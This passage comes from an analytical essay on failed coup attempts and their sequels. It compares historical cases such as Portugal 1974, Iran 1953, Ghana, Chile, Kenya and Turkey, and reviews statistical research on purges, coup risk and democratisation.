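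Other officers seem to have learned this only from the failure. Lourenço described a common belief that the regime was so rotten that once one unit rebelled, the rest would follow and it would fall. Vigário reports the same confidence among some officers at Caldas. They acted on it on 16 March, and the other units did not follow. Lourenço thought the great virtue of the April plan was that units all over the country acted at once, so that the main targets had already fallen when Salgueiro Maia's column reached Lisbon at about six. He would not call the March attempt a rehearsal, because nobody had meant it as one.

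Even with the new plan, the officers were unsure of winning. Otelo put the chance of success at 80 per cent. Vítor Alves, who had helped run the movement, said 20 per cent would have been enough to excite him. Crespo thought failure more likely and moved his family to a friend's house.

### 25 April

Part of the plan failed before it began, when the 1st Infantry Regiment at Amadora withdrew on 24 April. It had promised two companies to seize the DGS headquarters and the prison at Caxias, but the next day some of its troops appeared on the government's side. Otelo had other reasons to leave the headquarters alone. He expected the agents to shoot, and Major Jaime Neves had refused to take part if the police and the Portuguese Legion, the regime's militia, were among the first targets. The other units already had their orders and their signal and carried on, unlike in March, when the loss of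 one promised unit had left another marching alone.

The decision still led to deaths that evening, when agents in the building fired on a crowd, hitting 45 people and killing four. The police did not surrender until the next morning.

Salgueiro Maia's column of about 220 men took the Terreiro do Paço, the riverside square where the main ministries stood. At about ten o'clock a brigadier loyal to the government ordered a young officer to fire on Maia as he walked forward with a white handkerchief. The officer refused, and so did a tank gunner. On the river, the frigate *Almirante Gago Coutinho* had orders to shell the column, but her second-in-command and crew refused. The MFA had not planned these refusals, though naval officers had declared their neutrality six weeks earlier and the officers on both sides had served in the same war. Had the gunner obeyed, the April plan would probably be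 judged much less favourably now. Still, Otelo's plan ensured that the rebels already held the radio and the army's Lisbon headquarters when they met the government's remaining troops.

### What the government learned

The government had also prepared for a second attempt. On 16 March Caetano and the president, Américo Tomás, had sheltered at the Air Force base at Monsanto, on a hill in the west of Lisbon, while loyal troops dealt with the column. The general staff and the DGS then drew up a new defence plan, under which ministers would again take refuge at Monsanto.

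The government also had warning the day before. On the afternoon of 24 April Pereira de Carvalho told the army under-secretary, Colonel Viana de Lemos, that someone was removing radio equipment from the artillery barracks at Cascais, and that there were unusual movements at the cavalry school in Santarém, from which Salgueiro Maia's column would leave about twelve hours later. Viana de Lemos was not very worried and did nothing. That night Silva Pais told the defence minister that he could sleep soundly. The minister was still uneasy, and at about three in the morning he rang his colleague at the army ministry, who told him that all was quiet. Signals officers working for the MFA were listening to the call, and rebel troops were already leaving their barracks in Lisbon.

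Silva Pais woke Caetano, the head of government, at about five to tell him that the revolution was in the streets. He advised him to go to the headquarters of the National Republican Guard, a militarised police force, on the Largo do Carmo in the middle of the old city. The rebels also heard this conversation, so Otelo knew where Caetano was going before he arrived. Pimentel notes that the advice baffled people in the regime, since the building was a dead end. Otelo called it a mousetrap and later sent Salgueiro Maia to surround it. The ministers for the armed forces went to a different barracks, and by half past four in the afternoon Caetano had agreed to surrender.

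Monsanto might have kept Caetano out of Otelo's hands for longer, but the defence plan's deeper weakness was its reliance on loyal troops. The refuge had worked in March because units came to defend the government, and one of those Otelo saw arriving was the 5th Caçadores. The DGS had tapped the battalion's telephone the previous November and heard one of its captains receive the conspirators' contact details. At three in the morning on 25 April the battalion left its barracks on Otelo's orders, and half an hour later it was at the headquarters of the Lisbon military region.

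## Other first attempts, including those with no successful sequel

The Russian and Portuguese cases are well known because their second attempts succeeded. Anyone who picks cases for that reason will find a failure before every success, whether or not the failure helped.

### Why famous sequels mislead

Suppose 200 rulers each survive an attempt to overthrow them, and 20 of them fall to a second attempt within three years. The 20 winning groups will remember what their first defeat taught them. If the other 180 groups learned just as much, the lessons did not bring success, but a reader who studies only the 20 winners cannot find that out.

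The same 20 stories are consistent with very different effects of the first attempt. If 20 out of 200 similar rulers who had never faced an attempt also fell within three years, the early failures made no difference. If 40 of them fell, surviving an attempt made a ruler safer. The failures helped later plotters only if fewer than 20 fell. Finding out which is true requires counting the rulers who survived and comparable rulers who never faced an attempt. Comparable rulers are hard to find, because plotters tend to move against governments that are already in trouble.

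Researchers can also credit a failed attempt with a democratic transition that was already under way. Powell and colleagues cite Mali, where soldiers under Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew a dictator in March 1991 and began preparing elections. In July the interior minister, Lamine Diabira, tried to seize power. According to Touré, the plotters objected to handing the country to civilians. An elected president took office the following June, so a dataset with only the dates would show a failed coup followed by democracy within a year. In six of the 13 transitions that an earlier study had linked to failed coups, a successful coup had also occurred shortly before.

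The record of failed attempts has two faults that could distort a comparison. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, an academic study with a long appendix on coups, rechecks every failed attempt that Powell and Thyne listed. Its coders flag an attempt as possibly staged if the only evidence comes from the ruler and his opponents accuse him of arranging it to get rid of rivals. A purge after a staged attempt will look effective because there were no plotters to come back. The coders also leave out plots that were never acted on, so the plotters whom the police defeated most thoroughly, before they could act, are missing.

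A few cases are not enough to estimate the missing rates, but they can show that a supposed cause of success was also present where no successful attempt followed, or absent where a second attempt succeeded.

### Iran and Ghana: success within weeks

In August 1953 American and British intelligence officers and Iranian royalists tried twice in four days to remove Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had championed nationalising Iran's oil. The plan depended on the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, signing decrees that dismissed Mosaddegh and appointed General Fazlollah Zahedi. The shah hesitated for weeks, and one of the plotters had revealed the plan by the time they acted on the night of 15 August.

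The CIA's *The First Try, Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, a chapter of the agency's secret history of the operation, covers that night almost hour by hour. Mosaddegh's chief of staff, General Taghi Riahi, said he had learned every detail of the plot at five in the afternoon, yet he did not set out for his headquarters until eight. The agency thought the plot might still have worked if most of the participants had not been "inept or lacking in decision". Officers who knew that Riahi had been warned stayed where they were, while others who did not know went ahead with their arrests. As at Caldas, the units that moved could not tell who else was moving. Troops loyal to Mosaddegh arrested Colonel Nassiri, who was carrying the dismissal decree. Zahedi's chief of staff approached army headquarters, saw tanks and went into hiding. A radio jeep that should have kept the American embassy informed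 never arrived.

The shah fled to Baghdad and then to Rome. *Secrets of History* (Risen, 2000), a New York Times article based on a leaked copy of the full CIA history, reports that headquarters urged Kermit Roosevelt, who was running the operation in Tehran, to leave at once. Many of his Iranian agents were under arrest or on the run, and he could not find a printing press that the government was not watching. But Zahedi was still free, and he and Roosevelt agreed that the coup could work if they persuaded the public that Zahedi was the lawful prime minister.

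On 17 August the government, reassured by the shah's departure and the arrests, recalled most of the troops it had stationed around the city. That night Zahedi and several officers entered the embassy compound hidden in cars and planned a counter-attack for the 19th. That day, Iranian officers whom the CIA had recruited took command of a pro-shah demonstration on their own initiative and seized the government.

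It is unclear how much the first failure helped the plotters succeed. A later study by CIA historians gives Roosevelt most of the credit, because he saw that a military operation had turned into a political one. If so, the plotters learned from their failure within days. But the agency's original history attributed the success mostly to chance, according to Risen. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues in a book reviewed by the Washington Times (2010) that the CIA's operation failed midway and that officers opposed to Mosaddegh stepped in. The agency had reason to exaggerate its role, so its admission of luck is fairly credible and gives Bayandor some support. Still, the officers who acted on the 19th had been part of the network behind the first attempt. Iran is therefore the clearest case of the same plotters trying again, and it is also the clearest case of a government relaxing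 too early.

Success then made the Americans overconfident. In September 1953 Roosevelt warned an audience that included President Eisenhower, "Now we'll think we can walk on water, everywhere." The following year the CIA helped overthrow the government of Guatemala. According to the CIA's historians, the ease of the two operations convinced officials that they could change events in poor countries at will, and this belief lasted until the landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba failed in 1961.

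In Ghana, the successful seizure of power came 20 days after the failed uprising. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings of the air force led the first attempt on 15 May 1979, five weeks before elections that were due to end military rule. Africa Confidential, a newsletter on African politics, reported that one officer died and that the rebels held hostages, including the British military attaché, before surrendering. According to Graphic Online's *Lessons in Ghana's history*, the Recce Regiment put down the uprising.

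The government then put Rawlings on trial, and he used his testimony to accuse the country's leaders of corruption. On the morning of 4 June, when he was due before the court martial again, soldiers of the Fifth Battalion mutinied and freed him. Graphic Online's *June 6, 1979 and related matters (2)* describes announcements for and against the coup throughout the morning. The army commander, Major General Odartey-Wellington, died trying to stop it, and the chief of defence staff went on air to ask loyal troops to lay down their arms. A new junta was in place by midday.

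Powell and colleagues give 5 July 1979 for the successful coup in a table, which would make the gap 51 days, but Haynes (2023), in *Revolutionary populism and democracy in Ghana*, gives 4 June. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists a Ghanaian coup on 5 July 1978 that removed General Acheampong and another on 4 June 1979 that removed his successor, General Akuffo. Powell's table seems to combine the day and month of the first with the year of the second.

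Rawlings could not have applied any tactical lesson from May, because he was in custody while other men planned the mutiny. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, names two lieutenants and several corporals and privates who led it, and reports that his statements in court had inspired them and that they feared the government would kill him. The two groups' circles overlapped somewhat. EAUMF's *May 15, 1979*, a short history from a Ghanaian foundation, reports that Rawlings belonged to an underground movement of officers and had told a colleague, Boakye Djan, about his plan five days before he acted. It also reports that the court sentenced Rawlings to death, but that is hard to reconcile with a hearing scheduled for the day he went free.

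Rawlings's trial did more for his second attempt than his first attempt did, because it gave him an audience among soldiers who had taken no part in the first. He handed over to an elected government in September 1979 and took power again on 31 December 1981. In June 1983 rebel soldiers tried much the same method that the Fifth Battalion had used in June 1979, breaking open prisons in Accra, freeing detained comrades and seizing the broadcasting station, but troops loyal to Rawlings defeated them.

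### Chile and Niger: the defenders take over

On 29 June 1973 Lieutenant-Colonel Roberto Souper led tanks of the Second Armoured Regiment through Santiago to the presidential palace, hoping to overthrow Salvador Allende, Chile's elected socialist president. Souper had learned that the army was about to remove him from command, and he acted without the support of other units. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander-in-chief, went into the streets to end the revolt, which lasted a few hours and killed about 22 people. Leaders of Patria y Libertad, a far-right group that had encouraged the officers, took refuge in the Ecuadorian embassy. Augusto Pinochet, chief of the army's general staff, was one of the generals who helped Prats.

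Pinochet took power 74 days later. In the meantime Congress refused Allende a state of siege, lorry owners went on strike and workers occupied factories to defend the government. Senior officers of the three services began meeting to discuss the crisis, but Prats stood in their way. On 21 August officers' wives demonstrated outside his house, and he resigned when he found that many of his generals would not support him. Allende replaced him with Pinochet, who had sided with the government in June and whom Prats considered loyal. On 11 September the armed forces bombed the palace, and Allende killed himself as troops entered it.

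The officers who staged the September coup could have learned from the June revolt that one regiment was not enough and that Prats would fight. But the army commander's importance was obvious without the revolt. Pinochet later wrote that he had been planning the coup for more than a year, and other winners have made similar claims. Historians generally doubt his, since the other conspirators seem to have secured his agreement only on 9 September.

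In Niger, the successful coup came more than two years after the failed one. On the night of 30 March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum was due to be sworn in as president, soldiers attacked the presidential palace in Niamey. The presidential guard under General Abdourahamane Tchiani drove them off. The authorities blamed an air force captain, Sani Gourouza, whom police in Benin arrested some weeks later, and a military court eventually jailed him. On 26 July 2023 Tchiani's guard detained Bazoum in the same palace, and Tchiani declared himself head of state.

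Tchiani said he had acted because security was getting worse, but news reports at the time suggested that Bazoum had been about to replace him. Either way, the failed 2021 attempt contributed little to the 2023 coup beyond making Bazoum more dependent on Tchiani, who had saved him. Allende and Bazoum both punished the rebels they knew about, and an inquiry into the first attempt would have cleared the officers who later overthrew them. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Portugal's 5th Caçadores defended Caetano in March and worked for the MFA in April.

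### Munich and Moncada: years of waiting

Adolf Hitler's first attempt to seize power began in a Munich beer hall on 8 November 1923 and ended the next day, when police fired on his column in the city centre. Four policemen and about 15 of his supporters died. The authorities arrested him two days later and banned the Nazi party. At his trial the judges let him speak for hours, then sentenced him to five years, the minimum for high treason. He was free by Christmas 1924 and refounded the party two months later.

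After the putsch failed, Hitler changed his method. Kurt Ludecke, a follower who visited him in prison, later recalled him saying that the party would have to enter parliament instead of relying on an armed coup. In 1930 Hitler swore to a court in Leipzig that he would seek power only by legal means. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, a little over nine years after the putsch.

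The Nazis' switch to elections after the Munich putsch brought them almost nothing for years, so learning from defeat seems to explain only part of their later success. They won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928, 18 per cent in September 1930 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Contesting elections put the party in a position to gain from the crisis. Without the crisis, it would probably have failed at elections too, and few people would remember the putsch.

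The first attempt in Cuba ended in military defeat. On 26 July 1953, Fidel Castro and about 160 followers attacked army barracks in the east of the island, chiefly the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba. They hoped to capture weapons and set off a rising against the dictator Fulgencio Batista. Soldiers killed many of them after they surrendered. Castro received a 15-year sentence and turned his trial speech into a pamphlet, which his supporters distributed. Batista released him under an amnesty in May 1955.

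Castro's second attempt repeated part of the first one's mistake by relying on a rising in Santiago, which was supposed to coincide with his landing. He sailed from Mexico with 81 men. The rising took place on 30 November 1956 and failed. The boat arrived on 2 December, and within days the army had scattered the landing party, leaving about 20 men to regroup in the mountains. The guerrilla war that brought Castro to power in January 1959 grew out of this second failure more than out of the lessons of Moncada, although Moncada had made him well known.

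Rawlings, Hitler and Castro all gained more from their trials than from their attacks. But avoiding a public trial does not protect a government, since the Russian and Portuguese governments both fell without having brought their main prisoners to one.

### Kenya and Turkey: purges with no successful sequel

In the early hours of 1 August 1982, junior airmen took over the main post office, the airport, the central bank and the national broadcaster in Nairobi. They announced that a People's Redemption Council had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi and accused his government of corruption, tribalism and eroding civil rights. According to Powell and colleagues, the rising was amateurish and involved more looting than strategy. By the end of the day, Moi had declared it over.

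The airmen had captured more of the capital than Souper did in Santiago, and their complaints had wide support. But their failure was followed by Kenya's most authoritarian decade since independence. Moi disbanded the air force. He arrested and dismissed the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police, and replaced them with men he considered loyal. Many of the officials he removed were Kikuyu, the ethnic group of his predecessor, Jomo Kenyatta. Moi's allies suspected them of knowing about the plot and doing little to stop it.

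The purge soon reached people who had taken no part in the rising. The government detained opposition politicians and targeted journalists, lecturers and student leaders. The most powerful person purged was Charles Njonjo, a minister and former ally of Moi who had run several branches of internal security. Between December 1982 and June 1983 Moi used intermediaries to hint that Njonjo was a traitor. Njonjo lost his cabinet post, his party membership and his seat in parliament, and then faced a judicial inquiry. Moi called early elections for September 1983, in which many of Njonjo's supporters lost their seats.

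Powell and colleagues argue that Moi could not have moved so fast without the failed coup. They also point out that he had been moving in this direction for years and had made Kenya a one-party state by law two months before the airmen rose. So the rising probably affected the speed and reach of the purge more than its aim. No later attempt to overthrow Moi succeeded, even when riots broke out in 1990 and foreign donors froze aid in 1991. He legalised opposition parties, won the 1992 election and left office when his final term ended in 2002.

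In Turkey, soldiers tried to seize power on the evening of 15 July 2016. They blocked bridges in Istanbul, bombed the parliament in Ankara and sent a team to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had already left his hotel. The plotters had brought the operation forward by several hours after the intelligence service grew suspicious, so this attempt too was premature. Erdoğan called people into the streets, loyal units and police fought back, and the coup collapsed by the next day. About 250 people on the government's side died.

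Erdoğan called the uprising "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to cleanse the army. Within a day the authorities suspended 2,745 judges, too many to have investigated overnight, which suggests that officials already had lists of people they wanted to remove. During two years of emergency rule, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. It blamed the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied any part in it. Turkey has since gone through a currency crisis and devastating earthquakes without another coup attempt on that scale.

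Moi and Erdoğan rewarded the commanders who had stayed loyal. Moi put Mahmoud Mohamed, the general who had led the counter-attack in Nairobi, in charge of the force that replaced the air force. Erdoğan kept Hulusi Akar, whom the plotters had held hostage, as chief of the general staff and later made him defence minister. Bazoum, by contrast, was reportedly planning to dismiss the general who had saved his presidency.

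Burundi followed a similar course to Kenya after General Godefroid Niyombare tried to remove President Pierre Nkurunziza in May 2015. According to Powell and colleagues, the government first pursued dozens of senior officers, then carried out mass purges of Tutsi soldiers and executions, and destroyed independent news organisations. Nkurunziza remained president until 2020.

On 16 September 2015 in Burkina Faso, General Gilbert Diendéré's faction of the presidential guard arrested the interim president and prime minister, partly because a new electoral code barred allies of the former dictator from standing. Under pressure from protesters, foreign governments and the rest of the army, he gave up within a week. Parliament dissolved the guard regiment, a limited purge that still removed the threat it was aimed at, and an election took place that November. Other officers overthrew the elected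 president in January 2022. Whether the 2015 attempt had a successful sequel depends on how long a gap is allowed and whether a coup by unrelated officers counts.

### Ten first attempts compared

The table lists these cases alongside Russia and Portugal. An organisation counts as left intact if people able to make another attempt kept their network and, if they were soldiers, their posts and weapons.

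| First attempt | Time until a seizure of power | Leaders captured | Organisation left intact | New crisis in between | Same or different plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, July 1917 | 111 days | Some; Lenin escaped | Mostly | Yes, Kornilov's revolt | Same party, which had not planned the first |
| Portugal, March 1974 | 40 days | Most; Otelo escaped | Yes | No | Mostly different, same wider movement |
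| Iran, August 1953 | 4 days | Some; Zahedi escaped | Partly | Yes, the shah's flight | Mostly the same |
| Ghana, May 1979 | 20 days | Yes | Rawlings's group no, garrison yes | No | Different men, same leader |
| Chile, June 1973 | 74 days | Yes | Yes, the high command | Yes, strikes and Prats's resignation | Different; they had opposed the first |
| Niger, March 2021 | 28 months | Yes, after some weeks | Yes, the presidential guard | Unclear | Different; they had opposed the first |
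| Germany, November 1923 | 9 years | Yes | No; rebuilt from 1925 | Yes, the Depression | Same, by election and appointment |
| Cuba, July 1953 | 5 years 5 months | Yes | No; rebuilt from 1955 | Yes, growing opposition to Batista | Same leader, by guerrilla war |
| Kenya, August 1982 | None | Yes | No | Yes, 1990–91 | None |
| Turkey, July 2016 | None | Mostly | No | Yes, currency crisis from 2018 | None |

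Eight of the ten cases ended in a seizure of power, but this proportion does not show how often failed attempts lead to success, because most of these cases are famous for what came afterwards. Several entries are also judgement calls made with the outcome known, and a surviving organisation is easier to notice after it has taken power.

Capturing the leaders does not explain why some rulers fell and others lasted, because all ten governments caught at least some of the people behind the first attempt. Akuffo had the man who replaced him in custody, and Allende and Bazoum were holding the culprits when other officers overthrew them. A new crisis does not explain it either. The governments of Portugal and Ghana fell without one, while Moi and Erdoğan each survived a serious one.

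Learning from a failed attempt is also a poor general explanation for later success. In Ghana other soldiers carried out the successful coup, although it put Rawlings, who had led the first attempt, in power. In Chile and Niger the officers who took power had helped to crush the first attempt. Hitler and Castro did change their methods, but Hitler waited years for a crisis and Castro failed again before he succeeded. Iran and Portugal are better evidence for learning, since some of the same people reorganised a failed plan within weeks. But in Iran, Mosaddegh's decision to send his troops back to barracks mattered at least as much as anything Roosevelt had worked out. Plotters in Kenya and Turkey presumably learned something too, but had no chance to use it.

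In all six cases where power changed hands within about two years, people who could seize the capital still had their networks after the purge, and usually their commands. Where the government broke up the organisation, as in Germany and Cuba, the leaders needed years to return, and could do so only because the authorities had released them early. Kenya and Turkey broke up the organisations behind their failed coups and kept the leading suspects in prison or exile, or executed them.

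This pattern is partly true by definition, since nobody can take a capital without some kind of organisation. It is informative only where an observer could have seen the danger beforehand. That was possible in Russia, where the government had ordered the rebel regiments broken up and knew they were still in the city, and in Portugal, where the police had the names of plotters. It was nearly impossible in Chile and Niger, where each president was relying for protection on the organisation that overthrew him.

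A deep purge may also be a sign of a ruler's strength more than a cause of his safety. Moi and Erdoğan each had a strong ruling party and forces that defeated the rebels within a day, and Moi could abolish his air force within weeks. The Provisional Government depended on the Soviet's goodwill, and Kerensky could not get his own generals to accept the soldiers he wanted to send them. Caetano needed his captains to fight in Africa.

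## What statistical studies find after failed coups

Political scientists have listed every coup attempt they can verify since about 1950, so that their studies don't favour failed coups with famous sequels. They use these lists to compare what happened to different rulers after the attempts.

### How researchers count a failed coup

Several of these studies rely on a list of coup attempts that Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled from 14 earlier datasets in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Those datasets held 2,141 entries, and merging duplicates left 1,259 possible coups. Powell and Thyne checked these, mostly in newspaper archives, and rejected about 810. Of the rejected cases, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no open move against the ruler, and 153 were fighting by rebels outside the government. The final list has 457 attempts, of which 230 failed.

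Powell and Thyne call their seven-day limit for success "somewhat arbitrary". They decided against judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because plotters' real aims are almost impossible to establish. The limit can determine whether a coup counts as successful. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the interim president returned to office exactly seven days after General Diendéré's men arrested him. Powell and colleagues treat this as a failed coup, although the 2011 wording required plotters to hold power for "at least" seven days to succeed.

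Researchers also disagree about which failures to include. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, compares Powell and Thyne's failed coups with those in Colpus, a newer dataset, and finds a correlation of 0.70 within its sample, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pew Research Center reported a third count, 328 failures, in 2017. Successful coups are much easier to document because the country has a new ruler.

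Researchers have few cases to work with, whichever list of coup attempts they use. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a draft study based on an updated version of Powell and Thyne's list, reports 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is about one attempt for every 25 country-years, and only half of the attempts failed.

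### Whether a second attempt follows

None of these studies reports how often a successful coup follows a failed one within a few years. The lists give dates and outcomes, so someone could count the cases.

The average number of coup attempts per country does not show whether a failed coup makes another attempt more likely. *Mali celebrates after president's ouster but there are few good coups* (The Conversation, 2020), by an analyst who uses the CoupCast forecasting system, reports that countries with at least one coup attempt averaged five over 70 years. It also reports that the risk stays raised for up to 25 years after an attempt. The average of five comes from 466 attempts in 95 countries, or 4.9 each, and would be the same if attempts had no effect on one another and some countries were simply more prone to coups. The article also counts failed and successful coups together.

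Jun Koga, who now publishes as Jun Sudduth, addressed the question more directly in her 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. She followed 432 dictators in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003, about 3,200 years of rule, and estimated each dictator's yearly chance of facing a failed coup, depending on whether he had already survived one. The estimates in the table assume that the first failed coup came in his second year in power, when failed coups were most common.

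| Years since the first failed coup | Chance of another failed coup that year | Chance for a dictator who had not faced one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Compounded over three years, the yearly figures give a dictator who has survived one coup about a 13 per cent chance of facing another failed coup, against under 6 per cent for other dictators. The yearly difference is statistically significant for the first five years.

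Koga found no significant change after a failed coup in the chance that another would overthrow the dictator, or in the chance of an attempt of any kind. Her explanation is that a failed coup shows most officers that too few of their colleagues would join another, while a few extremists try anyway and lose. But some dictators may have weak, persistent enemies who would have tried several times however the first attempt turned out.

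Her results give little support to either of the stronger claims about failure, that plotters learn from it how to win or that it cripples them. She did not detect an increase in successful coups after failed ones, or a decrease in attempts. Because successful coups are rare, though, she could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Koga's results also provide almost no evidence about second attempts that come within weeks of the first, as in Portugal, because she counts a dictator as having survived a coup only from the following calendar year. Caetano and Ghana's General Akuffo both fell within weeks of the first attempt, so her method would count them as having lost power without first surviving a coup. Russia, Iran and Chile are outside her sample, but there too the second attempt came in the same calendar year as the first.

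As a rough benchmark, the average dictator in her sample had about a 4 per cent chance of losing power to a coup in any given year. At that rate, 11 or 12 out of every 100 would lose power this way within three years even if an earlier failed coup made no difference. The share of rulers who survived one coup and fell to the next within three years would have to be well above that to suggest that failure helps plotters.

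### What rulers gain from a purge

The most direct study of purges is *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018). It compares how severely leaders punished people after surviving a coup attempt with how long they then stayed in office. Leaders who purged lasted longer, and among authoritarian rulers more severe purges went with longer tenure. Purging did not help democratic leaders stay in office, perhaps because voters remove them more often than colleagues do. Changes in military spending did not lengthen leaders' time in office, which counts against the idea that a ruler can buy the army's loyalty after an attempt.

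All the rulers in this comparison had survived a coup attempt, so the finding is about how rulers respond to an attempt, not whether the attempt itself made them safer. It also depends on the definition of a purge, and scholars have not agreed on one, according to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*.

Portugal shows why the definition of a purge matters. Koga graded purges by the rank of the victims, from only soldiers at the lowest grade to the most senior posts, such as chief of the general staff, at the highest. Caetano's dismissal of the chief of the general staff and his deputy in March 1974 would earn the highest grade, yet most of the captains who overthrew him in April had kept their commands.

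According to Timoneda and colleagues, Bokobza and colleagues found that dictators purge their cabinets after failed coups and are especially likely to remove senior ministers and those in strategic posts. The study estimates each minister's chance of losing office and allows for lasting differences between countries or leaders, according to a replication report by Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues. Cabinet purges remove the people best placed to succeed the ruler, but they would not have removed the plotters in Lisbon, who were mostly captains and majors.

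Timoneda and colleagues studied the growth of a dictator's personal power, a broader change than purges. They scored it from 0 to 1 using eight indicators, including whether the dictator personally controls the security forces, has a guard loyal only to him, and can appoint senior officials without consulting anyone. Their data cover 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and include 139 failed coups. The score rose by 0.009 in an average year without a coup attempt, but by 0.06 when the dictator survived one.

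They then compared the same dictators in the three years before and after a failed coup, allowing for national income, economic growth, oil revenue and military spending. The score was about 0.07 higher afterwards. When they used the whole period of their data, the estimate was only 0.04 to 0.06 and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars had no similar effect, so the increase seems to depend on the threat coming from inside the regime.

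Their leading example is Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in Libya in 1969 and at first ruled through a council of 12 officers. After some of its members joined a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five and abolished it two years later. He also began to give important security posts to men from his own tribe and, later, his family. Air force men tried to overthrow him in 1980, and another coup failed in 1993, but he ruled until a civil war removed him in 2011. This fits Koga's finding that leaders who survive a coup face more failed coups but are no more likely to be overthrown by one.

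Dictators who gather power also provoke coups, which weakens this evidence. Timoneda and colleagues accept that officers may stage a coup to stop a ruler from strengthening himself at their expense. Such a ruler would probably have gone on gathering power without a coup attempt. Kenya's President Moi, for example, was already doing so before the rising of 1982. Comparing a dictator with his own past accounts for differences between rulers, but not fully for a trend that had already begun. Timoneda and colleagues also tried to build a comparison group from similar regimes that had no failed coup, which should help if those regimes were on the same path.

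### Why a purge is hard to separate from the strength behind it

Purging is dangerous for a ruler who is already weak. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, and Musharraf's supporters removed Sharif within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, concludes from cases like these that dictators purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, not when it is high. Officers facing a purge compare their chance of overthrowing the dictator now with their chance later. Suppose a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success today and will have a 30 per cent chance next year if the dictator leaves the officers alone. He can dismiss enough of them to bring next year's chance down to 10 per cent, and the rest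 gain nothing by acting now. If the chance today were already 30 per cent, any purge would give them a reason to act immediately.

Sudduth argues that a dictator can purge the military most safely just after taking power in a coup, because his victory has shown that enough officers support him. She tested this argument on military purges by 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003. The estimates in her dissertation are consistent with it, though the effect is modest. A dictator with a 4 per cent risk of losing power to a coup had about a 5 per cent chance of purging the military that year, compared with about 4 per cent for a dictator with a 10 per cent risk.

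Koga made those estimates by predicting each dictator's coup risk from other facts, such as the military budget and ethnic divisions among the elite. The method works only if these facts affect purges through coup risk alone. This is doubtful for the budget, since a ruler who pays his officers well may have less need to dismiss them.

If Sudduth is right, the rulers who purged in Easton and Siverson's study had longer careers partly because they were already stronger. Purging may still help a ruler, but simply comparing those who purged with those who did not dare to will exaggerate how much. A comparison can also understate the benefit, because a ruler who purges because he knows of a dangerous conspiracy starts in a worse position than one who sees no need to purge.

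Another problem is that purges take time. Kerensky's government had not finished its transfers from the Petrograd garrison when it fell, and a researcher might have recorded a much larger purge had it lasted another year. Rulers who fall quickly will therefore tend to look more lenient than those who last, even if purges have no effect on survival. To avoid this, a study has to date each stage of a purge and compare rulers who had survived equally long by then.

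The best test would compare equally strong rulers whose purges differed by accident, for instance because the police found one group's membership list and missed another's. Until someone finds enough such cases, we can reasonably believe that purges help authoritarian rulers survive, but we can't reliably estimate how much.

### The claim that failed coups lead to democracy

In a more hopeful 2016 study using data from 1950 to 2008, Thyne and Powell found that a recent failed coup roughly doubles an authoritarian regime's chance of becoming a democracy. They counted a country as democratic once it reached +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. Successful coups had about the same effect. Thyne and Powell acknowledged that democratisation was still rare after failed coups and that bad outcomes were far more likely.

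Powell, Mwita Chacha and Gary Smith later examined the 13 transitions behind the result. Six had also followed a successful coup, and in five others the ruler had lost power in some other way. An assassin killed Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, for example, and protests drove Marcos Pérez Jiménez out of Venezuela. In these 11 cases, the ruler's fall is a more likely cause of democracy than the failed coup.

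The remaining cases are Madagascar and Zambia. In Madagascar, the president had lifted censorship and scheduled elections before a small group seized a radio station in July 1992. The group's members were followers of a radical preacher, so the event may not have been a coup.

Zambia's President Kaunda had promised a referendum on one-party rule before soldiers tried to overthrow him in June 1990. After the coup failed, he dropped the referendum and allowed a multiparty election. Powell and colleagues accept this as some evidence that a failed coup changed a government's policy.

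Portugal is one of the 13 cases. Its transition is listed under 1976, with a successful coup on 25 April 1974 and a failed one on 25 November 1975. A statistical model that included only failed coups would attribute Portugal's democracy partly to the 1975 failure, although that democracy began with the overthrow of Caetano in 1974.

The case-by-case reply also has limits, because its detailed histories cover only Africa and another common measure of democracy would have given 23 transitions to explain instead of 13. But Timoneda and colleagues cite a statistical replication by Chin, one of their co-authors, that supports the critics. It found that some kinds of successful coup made democracy more likely and that failed coups did not. Freedom House's *Even When Coups Fail, the Effects Often Linger for Years* (2016) also concluded from the organization's own ratings that democratic conditions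 usually stay worse long after a failed coup.

Powell and colleagues propose instead that a failed coup pushes a country further along its existing course. This is plausible but hard to test. The course is clear where elections were already scheduled, as in Burkina Faso. It is much less clear in Zambia, where Kaunda's security forces killed nearly 30 protesters in the same weeks that he promised the referendum. In hindsight, either the repression or the promise could be taken as his existing course.

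### What averages over coups can say about a mass movement

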